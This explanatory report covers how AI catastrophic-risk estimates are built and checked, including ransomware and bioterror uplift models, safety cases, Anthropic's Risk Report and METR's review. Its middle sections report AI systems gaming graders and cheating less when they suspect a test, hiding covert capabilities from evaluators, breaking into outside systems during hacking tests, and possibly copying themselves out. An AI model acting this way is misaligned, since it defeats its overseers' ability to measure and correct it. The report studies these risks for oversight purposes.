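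In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the risk appeared to fall. One reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a side effect of how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

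average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of groups in the baseline is 10, with a range of 1 to 61 and an average of 17. If a simulated expert also answers 10 but gives a range of 6 to 14, the average drops by 41%, to 10, even though the most likely number is the same. If this happens to three terms, their product drops by about 80%. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. The same effect lowered individual terms in other models, so some of the reported increases are probably too small.

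The choice of experts matters even more. Human experts answered the questions only for the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Their estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, and a small share of very high values pulled up the human average. The other eight models use only simulated experts' estimates, which one human reviewer checked for implausible values.

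Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first. This is reasonable within one model, but a ranking of the nine scenarios would be affected by the problem with the ranges.

The late-2025 column is also out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run, which is much harder than most of the tasks in these benchmarks. The column for an AI that solves every task is now the better starting point, but the risk model cannot represent any improvement beyond that.

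The estimated losses with AI are probably too high, because the model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access to correct the second problem. If only one group in four got past the safeguards, the AI of late 2025 would raise the yearly loss from $104 million to about $140 million instead of $246 million.

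### Righetti's model of a lone biological attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly probability that one to five people, without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000.

There are few past cases of biological attack. Attacks between 1970 and 2019 killed nine people in total, and none successfully used an infectious virus. One database lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which 10 succeeded. Righetti uses this 21% success rate as one guide to how often attackers overcome practical obstacles, though failed attempts are less likely to be recorded. Only about two cases in 30 years involved someone with a science degree who might plausibly have chosen an epidemic virus if one had been within reach.

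Righetti then asks what would follow if a trial found that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory. The scenario also assumes that AI can help them plan an attack. In the table, an arrow marks each value that changes. Simple multiplication gives the values in the rows for capable people and expected attacks.

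| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
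| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

With AI, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.008 to 0.057 a year. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. The published simulation gives similar figures of 0.15% and 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75% for the second. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the expected attacks without AI and about a fifth with it.

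Righetti assumes that the help with planning raises the success rate outside the laboratory, but that people who need AI to make the virus are less able than those who don't, and that these two effects roughly cancel. The help therefore has no visible effect on the numbers.

The median simulated death toll rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths equal about $100 billion a year. The averages are higher than the medians because a few simulations produce enormous losses. The 90% range with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and a lognormal (a standard skewed curve) with that median and spread has an average of roughly 60,000. A decision-maker who weighs the cost of safeguards against expected deaths should use the average.

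In a second scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are larger.

### The assumptions that matter most

The laboratory trial measures only some of the changes in the first scenario. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Changes included | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
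|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for PhDs and everyone else | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others are willing to try | 1.1% |

The 10-point rise accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that people are more likely to attempt an attack when they expect it to work. That assumption is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill can test it.

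Willingness is also the hardest term to estimate. Righetti's rate for graduates, 0.03 per million a year, lies between the 0.01 suggested by the two past cases and the 0.1 suggested by known plots against US presidents. Its 90% range spans a factor of 100. The public record may also miss most plots. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the US this century, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate exceeds ten a year, about 30 times the publicly known rate.

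If the willingness to start an epidemic were 30 times higher than Righetti assumes, the yearly probability of such an epidemic without AI would be nearly 5%, and the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be only about 23%. The absence of such an epidemic in the past 30 years is therefore some evidence against a rate that high, but does not rule it out, especially since fewer people had the necessary skills 30 years ago.

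The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic combines three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks that design, and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up. Forecasters split into two camps on the first question. If no known design would work, the risk from known viruses is zero. If one would, the chance of an epidemic is 40% (50% times 80%). The 16% averages these two cases, so research that settled the question would change the estimate a great deal.

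The estimate also depends on the size of the epidemic. Righetti bases the average of 2.5 million deaths on the record of natural epidemics, and most estimates from that record lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their apparent support is not independent. Even so, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

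The Active Site trial, which came after most of this work, provides evidence on the laboratory term. Novices with access to mid-2025 AI models did slightly worse on the core tasks than novices without access, so the trial did not show the 10-point rise. It did not exclude such a rise either, because the top of its confidence interval is 2.62 times the 6.6% success rate without AI. That is about 17%, a rise of almost 11 points.

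The 6.6% may matter more, because Righetti assumed that only 1% of graduates could make the virus without AI. If 6.6% could, the baseline probability would double to about 0.34% a year. This is probably too high, since the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one process. *Bio hazards* quotes Righetti, a co-author of Active Site's study, as saying that we should not dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded.

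### What would overturn each model

Both models multiply the number of attackers by their chance of success and the damage they do, but they draw on very different evidence.

| | SaferAI's ransomware model | Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Thousands a year | None, and about two near cases |
| Best-known term | Ransom payments | Number of qualified people |
| Least-known term | Failed attempts, which rarely become public | How many people want to start an epidemic |
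| Test result that changes the estimate | Hardest benchmark task that the AI solves | Share of people who succeed in a laboratory trial |
| How success is divided | Nine stages | Laboratory work, practical obstacles, spread |

SaferAI can update its estimate within a day of a new model's release, because benchmarks are quick to run. But someone has to judge what solving a hacking puzzle implies for a real break-in. Righetti's test measures almost exactly the quantity used in the estimate, so interpreting the result takes less judgement. But a trial on this scale takes about a year, by which time newer models are available.

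Crime statistics could show that SaferAI's model is wrong. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that a model must be reviewed if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses do not change. A doubling would be much harder to detect, because in the surveys that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in the next without any obvious connection to AI. The model also covers only about ten groups, and no statistics count their victims separately.

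Waiting for outcomes would reveal little about whether Righetti's estimate is right. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is about 98% if the yearly probability is 0.16%, and 89% if it is 1.1%, so such a decade would hardly favour one figure over the other. Only evidence about the model's separate terms can change the estimate soon. A larger trial with current AI models would test the laboratory term, and testers could check one of the practical obstacles by trying to get suspicious DNA orders past suppliers. Evidence about willingness would have to come mainly from police and intelligence agencies, which may know of plots that never became public.

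## Arguing that the probability is low: safety cases and company risk reports

Righetti had few past attacks to learn from but could still count the people with the right training. Someone estimating the probability of harm from *misalignment*, where an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend, has nothing comparable to count. No misaligned system has yet caused a catastrophe, but as with the theft of a model, a few years without one is weak evidence that the probability is low, especially since most of those years involved weaker systems than today's.

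According to Jackson and colleagues, research on catastrophic AI risk mostly describes scenarios in words and has few methods for assigning them probabilities. Developers still have to decide whether to use their models, so they use indirect evidence to argue that the risk is low.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is an argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A critic can then point to the exact claim that fails.

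Suppose the developer of the invoice agent claims that the risk of the agent deliberately diverting customers' money is acceptably low. The developer could argue that the agent can't do this without getting caught, that the approval step would stop it, or that the agent wouldn't try. The first argument holds only until the developer switches to a more capable model. The third is harder to support, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

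### How doubts accumulate

If the main claim holds only when ten smaller claims are all true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all ten is much lower. For independent claims, it is:

0.95^10 = 60%

To be 95% confident in all ten claims, the developer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. Few claims about the behaviour of AI models have enough evidence to justify that much confidence.

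Claims in a safety case are rarely independent. When a case has ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true depends on how their errors are related. If a single mistake would make all ten false and nothing else could make any of them false, it is 95%. If no two claims could be false together, it is 50%. It can never be higher than the confidence in the least certain claim.

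A system can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 40% chance that the argument fails does not imply a 40% chance of disaster. Suppose the yearly probability of harm is 0.01% if all ten claims are true and 1% if any is false. The overall probability is then (0.6 × 0.01%) + (0.4 × 1%), or about 0.4%. A developer that reported 0.01% would leave out the possibility that the argument is wrong, which accounts for nearly all of the risk.

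### Several lines of evidence for one claim

We can be more confident in a claim when separate lines of evidence support it, because if one fails, the others still support the claim. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden misalignment. It runs four checks that never raise false alarms but would each miss the problem 20% of the time. All four find nothing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four would miss a real problem is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, and the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.02%.

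Multiplying the doubts is wrong if the checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose 5% of misaligned models could hide from all four checks, and the checks worked as before on the rest. The probability of misalignment would then fall only to about 0.6%, roughly 30 times the first answer. A fifth check that the same models could fool would hardly lower it further. The developer would learn more by testing whether its model can hide from checks.

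### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of 15 July, the probability of harm was low for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It counts as harm a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, but not honest mistakes or careless code.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds that it already has reason to believe exist and kinds that it doesn't know about. Unknown misalignment can be *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

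probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the claims about its terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Severe forms "very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3) | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
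| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm from severe forms is "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on to notice misbehaviour. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing down the steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during these tests, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

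For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to finish a task, not from a systematic hidden aim. Mowshowitz finds the claim reasonable when applied to catastrophes but thinks Anthropic may be too sure about the models' motives.

Claim 3 has four lines of evidence, and the wording of each shows how much weight Anthropic gives it:

- Experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
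- Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", because the results were easy to notice.
- The particular training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of how the models behave, makes it "unlikely".

From these lines of evidence, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". The conclusion can be stronger than any single line because each supports it even if the others fail, whereas a conclusion that depended on every claim in a chain could be no stronger than the weakest claim. How much combining the lines strengthens the conclusion depends on how often they would fail together. At least two of them, the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment, assume that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment, so both are weak if Claim 1 is false.

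The case for Claim 4 is weaker, and Anthropic says it has less confidence in it. Part of the argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models aren't capable enough. One of Anthropic's experiments shows why behaviour that depends on context is hard to rule out. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model cheated more when it had reason to think it was being graded, but otherwise looked fairly well aligned. When the researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test required it not to cheat.

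Claim 5 relies on Anthropic's expectation that a misaligned model would have to try several times, that monitoring would cover some of the attempts, and that people would then step in. If Anthropic had a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. For irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, one successful attempt may be enough, so the relevant chance of noticing is closer to 20%. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would probably detect and contain such an escape, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

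Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 outright. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, Anthropic's detection methods have already failed, so there is little reason to expect them to prevent the harm. This objection is convincing, but it matters less than it seems because Anthropic relies mainly on Claim 3 for this kind of misalignment.

The last two claims concern what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. The routes include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in the code or training data of later models, and influencing governments. Mowshowitz objects that the safety of eight foreseen routes is little evidence that unforeseen ones are safe, since Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low, because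 it is hard to create undetected and few people would want a catastrophe. But someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

### When "we saw nothing" is weak evidence

Several of these claims depend on Anthropic not having seen something, so their strength depends on how well it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic did not know about this break-in when it rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February.

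Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence, partly because the four known incidents served as a test of the search. But four is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, finding all four is compatible with a search that misses about half of all such incidents, even if the unknown ones are as easy to spot as the known ones.

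### From eight claims to one rating

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, but Anthropic raised it to "low" in August.

Anthropic did not calculate its rating of "low". It concluded from its claims that the risk from natural misalignment through the eight routes was very low, but chose "low" because recent security incidents had made it less certain. It added that the arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz points out that they can't, because Claim 8 already rates deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium", as he had expected stronger arguments and was slightly less confident after reading these.

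Mowshowitz also found no strict definition separating "very low" from "low". The words for individual claims seem to form a ranking, with "very unlikely" the strongest, then "unlikely", then "somewhat unlikely". In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it would call catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if, for example, models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. The example shows which conditions Anthropic finds reassuring, but not how probable it thinks the harm is.

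### METR's review

In October, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

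The reason determines how long the rating will remain valid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 0.1% chance that a misaligned model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 0.005%. If the 0.1% rises to 5% for the next model and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 0.25%, or 50 times as high. So METR's agreement about Anthropic's models as of July doesn't automatically apply to Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

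Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone can make these criticisms and still agree that the risk was low, but the criticisms make Anthropic's rating weaker evidence of that. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer's methods would give a safe model a "low" rating 95% of the time. If the methods would also give a dangerous model that rating 70% of the time, a "low" rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to 7.6%. If they would give a dangerous model that rating only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to 1.2%.

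The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

METR has previously judged a risk rating separately from the argument for it. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR had access to much more private data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July. But the "low" rating alone doesn't show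 that METR disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. METR thought the models might already have passed it.

### Words or numbers?

Anthropic reports that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the risks from automated research. This is a reason to describe the likelihood in words rather than numbers, since people with different estimates can then agree on the same conclusion. Words also avoid false precision.

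The disadvantage is that readers can't tell what probability they are agreeing with. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this by defining "unlikely" as a probability of at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. On that scale, Anthropic's statement that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" would allow up to a 10% chance that it exists. Anthropic may mean a far smaller probability, but its wording doesn't specify one.

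Verbal ratings also can't be combined into an overall probability. Suppose a company rates each of eight independent routes to catastrophe as "very low". The probability of at least one catastrophe is 0.8% if "very low" means 0.1%, but 7.7% if it means 1%, and few people would call 7.7% very low.

Vague claims are also hard to disprove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have investigators produce and publish much more evidence than check companies' current claims. More evidence is needed, but a company can state its claims more precisely without waiting for it, and this would show which evidence could change its conclusions.

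Assessors could state how likely the harm is separately from how sure they are. The US CDC's *What is a Qualitative Risk Assessment?* describes rating an outbreak's likelihood and impact, then separately stating confidence based on the quality of the evidence. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" combined likelihood and confidence in one rating. If the company had written "very low, with less confidence than in February", readers would have known that its best guess had hardly changed and that its evidence had become weaker.

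Guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) goes further, advising assessors to quantify the uncertainty where they can, unless the law or the decision-maker requires an unqualified conclusion. If they can't reach a conclusion, the guidance advises them to describe the main sources of uncertainty that prevent it.

For misalignment, a wide numerical range with reasons would be better than just the word "low". If a company's experts disagree, it can publish their separate estimates, which would show whether they differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Numbers would also make outside reviews easier to interpret. Anthropic and METR both called the risk low, but if Anthropic meant 0.1% and METR meant 2%, their estimates would differ by a factor of 20.

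## Checking whether an estimate is right

Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low, but they could both be wrong. The strongest check on a probability is to compare it with what happens. When that is impossible, an assessor can compare parts of the estimate with available evidence, such as records of smaller harms. Checking the calculation is weaker, because it can expose a mistake but can't show that the answer is right.

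### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A single outcome reveals little about whether a probability estimate was right. If a developer puts the chance of an incident at 10% and the incident happens, the developer may have been wrong or just unlucky. With many forecasts, an assessor can check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 independent events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen, and the count will fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. A count of 40 would therefore show that the stated probabilities were too low. With only 20 such forecasts, even a count of zero would be weak evidence that the probabilities were too high, because a calibrated forecaster would get that result 12% of the time.

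The *Brier score* measures the error in each forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

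The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating a risk or playing it down. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while forecasts of 0% and 20% both score 0.10.

Forecasters also get a better Brier score for telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose 10 of 100 companies lose money to fraud in a year. A forecaster who gives every company a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which companies to protect. A second forecaster gives 40% to 20 companies, eight of which lose money, and 2.5% to the other 80, two of which do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.068 compared with 0.09.

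For very rare events, the Brier score hardly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% score 0.998 and 0.980 if the disaster happens, and both score almost zero if it doesn't. A logarithmic score separates them better, but only once the disaster has happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the two forecasts would score 6.9 and 4.6 after a disaster.

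### Why quiet years prove so little

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, and ten years then pass without one. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999^10, or 99.0%, on the first estimate and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, on the second. The record favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 52% chance.

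It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, whereas a single catastrophe within the ten years would favour the higher estimate by about nine to one. Experience can therefore quickly show that an estimate is too low, but no AI system stays the same for long enough to show that a low estimate is right.

Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma in their September 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but people build these models to help prevent those outcomes. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, and near misses are poorly documented.

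The workshop did not resolve the dilemma. Participants proposed testing parts of a risk model separately, measuring how stable its results are, and tracking its assumptions. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model is meant to support reasonable decisions, which doesn't require perfect predictions. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how accurate a model must be. They also warn that without agreed standards, the field may produce models of dubious value.

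### Back-testing on smaller harms

*Back-testing* means running a risk model on a past period and comparing its results with the records. Fraud and ransomware are common enough for this, but epidemics started by a lone attacker are not.

The earlier calculation for the invoice agent gave 0.2 bad payments of more than €10,000 per company per year, or 20 a year across 100 customers. If the developer recorded 45 in a year, either a term in the calculation is wrong or one trick worked on many customers at once. If it recorded 22, the estimated frequency is about right, though two errors could still be cancelling out.

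An estimate that is right about small losses may still be wrong about large ones. If none of the 22 payments was above €1 million, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of bad payments are that large. The smaller payments are good evidence about the larger ones to the extent that both go wrong in the same way. If a second person approves everything above €1 million, the smaller payments don't show how often that person makes mistakes.

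An analyst should also test the model on records that were not used to build it. For example, the analyst can build the model on data up to 2024, then compare its predictions for 2025 with the actual losses. If the model had been adjusted until it matched the 2025 losses, the match would not show that it can predict losses.

Estimates for crimes that involve AI are hard to check against records. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely, especially on the amount of damage, and often establish that an attack happened without describing the tools. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. Attacks that did not involve AI are also becoming harder to find, so analysts are losing the baseline for measuring uplift. They may eventually have to rely on trials in which researchers control who has access to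 AI.

Even with good records, it would be hard to establish that AI caused a change because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the abilities of AI models and the crime figures are changing at the same time. They advise anyone who attempts such an analysis to record the best open model and the best closed model at each date, because the two allow different uses.

They also predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough to show up in security companies' data. This may be optimistic. In the simulated experts' answers for the ransomware model above, attempts per group rose only from 200 to 250 a year, and a 25% change would be easy to miss in figures that vary so much from year to year.

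### Comparing test rates with rates in service

A developer can also compare the failure rate it measured before release with the rate afterwards. OpenAI did this in the simulated deployment study described earlier. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was about 20-fold, far larger than its typical error. An analyst who needs a failure rate for a serious harm should therefore look at the worst errors as well as the typical ones.

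Past errors show how wide the range around the next estimate should be. Suppose that after a developer's last five releases, the failure rate in real use was 0.6, 1, 1.5, 3 and 8 times the rate in tests. A new version fails on one test invoice in 10,000. The average of the five ratios is 2.8, so the best guess for the rate in real use is 2.8 in 10,000, and the range should cover at least 0.6 to 8 in 10,000. Testing more invoices would not narrow that range much, because a larger test reduces sampling error but not the difference between the test and real use.

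This comparison can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. If the same automated grader checks both sets of results and misses half the failures in each, the two rates can match even though both are half the true rate. People need to check a sample of the cases the grader passed.

The comparison can also make a forecast look worse than it was. If a developer finds a fault in testing and fixes it before release, it will see fewer failures than it forecast, even though the forecast was useful. The developer should therefore record every change it made between the test and the release, and repeat the test on the final version.

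### Testing one link at a time

When the final harm is too rare to observe, testers can still check some of the steps that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues call this *partial validation*. They suggest comparing the results of uplift trials with the risk model's figures before adding those results to the model, because once an analyst has used a result as an input, the model's agreement with it is no longer evidence that the model is right.

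SaferAI hopes to publish predictions of the size of the effect before trials of AI assistance in hacking begin. Murray and colleagues expect such trials to be the least noisy real-world evidence that they can predict in advance. In the Active Site trial, the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI was about five times too high. Without a recorded forecast, people could easily have said afterwards that they expected the low figure.

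An estimate built from a chain of steps can be wrong even when every step passes its test. In the example of the skilled forgeries, separate tests of the agent and the reviewer were accurate, but multiplying their results gave only a fifth of the true number of bad payments, because the same forgeries fooled both. An assessor should look for at least one test of two neighbouring steps together, preferably the two most likely to fail for the same reason.

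### Changing the inputs

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs to an estimate to see how much the result moves. For the invoice agent, the central estimate was an 18% chance of a bad payment in a year. The table shows how that estimate changes as each input is varied across its plausible range while the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Yearly chance of a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
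| Hostile emails a year | 25 to 100 | 10% to 33% |
| Share that the agent obeys | 0.5% to 10% | 2.5% to 39% |
| Share of bad payments that review misses | 5% to 20% | 10% to 33% |

The agent's obedience affects the result most, as it did in the simulation. If a large change in an input barely changes the result, an assessor need not spend long arguing about that input.

However, the largest change in this example came from allowing the agent and the reviewer to fail on the same emails, which raised the chance to 63%. This changes the model's structure, not one of its three inputs, so an analysis that varies only the inputs would miss it.

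Changing one input at a time also doesn't show clearly how much each contributes when several change together, because the answer depends on the order in which we change them. Suppose the number of hostile emails doubles and the share that the agent obeys triples, so the expected number of bad payments rises from 0.2 to 1.2 a year. If we change the number of emails first, it adds 0.2 and the share obeyed adds 0.8. If we change the share obeyed first, it adds 0.4 and the number of emails adds 0.6. The *Shapley value* of each input is its average contribution over all possible orders, which is 0.4 for the number of emails and 0.6 for the share obeyed.

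The workshop's participants suggested calculating these values with answers from several expert panels. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same, the model is at least coherent, though it may still not describe the real world. If the most important input changes from panel to panel, the model is not ready to be used for choosing safeguards.

Some errors affect many terms at once. For example, Murray and colleagues describe a test that understates an AI system's capability, which makes every term based on its score too low. If an estimate multiplies nine terms that are each 10% too low, the result is only 39% of what it should be. Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of such a shared error to matter more than any other single parameter once analysts include it in their models. Varying the terms one at a time would make it look unimportant.

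An even simpler check is to make a change that should obviously raise or lower the estimate. SaferAI described stronger attackers and better-defended targets to its simulated experts and found that their estimates moved in the right direction. This check catches only blunders, but it takes very little time.

### Building a second model

Two groups that model the same risk separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field needs several models of each risk. We should be more confident in a result when models built on different assumptions agree on it, and where they disagree, we can see which assumptions matter.

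The models can also be useful when their totals differ. Suppose a company estimates the yearly loss from a type of fraud at €400,000 with one model and €40,000 with another, but in both models a second approver would prevent more of the loss than a better email filter. If the two measures cost about the same, the company can choose the approver without knowing which total is right. But it can't use this agreement to show that the loss is below a limit of €100,000.

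Weather forecasters and climate scientists often average several models, giving more weight to those with better predictive records. Models of AI catastrophes can't be weighted this way because there are no results to check them against, whereas weather forecasters get new results every day. If three models give yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%, the plain average is 1.1%, and most of it comes from the third model. Finding out why that model's estimate is so much higher is more useful than adjusting its weight.

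The models also have to be independent. SaferAI estimated the same quantities from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and the two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows the method is consistent, but the same simulated experts produced both sets and could have made the same mistake twice. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods doesn't rule out both being wrong.

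Insurers could provide more independent estimates of a disaster's cost, though not of its probability. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes an exercise in which many companies would estimate their losses from the same invented AI disaster. If the estimates for similar businesses differed by a factor of 100, nobody should put much trust in any one of them.

An outside review can test a developer's argument without providing a second risk model. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, tested the company's argument using the company's own account of the evidence. Participants in the workshop wanted outside evaluators to challenge developers' risk models with independent information. They also thought an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it.

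### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

Most estimates get at least one expert review, but it is rarely clear whether the reviewer would notice a mistake. To test this, SaferAI took 12 probabilities from its ransomware model, changed three of them, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review.

| Step | SaferAI's own value | Planted value | Expert's response |
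|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three errors, and each comment pointed towards SaferAI's own value. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cybercrime. One reviewer and three errors are too few to support that conclusion, because a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Testing the review process this way is still a good idea, and other developers should copy it.

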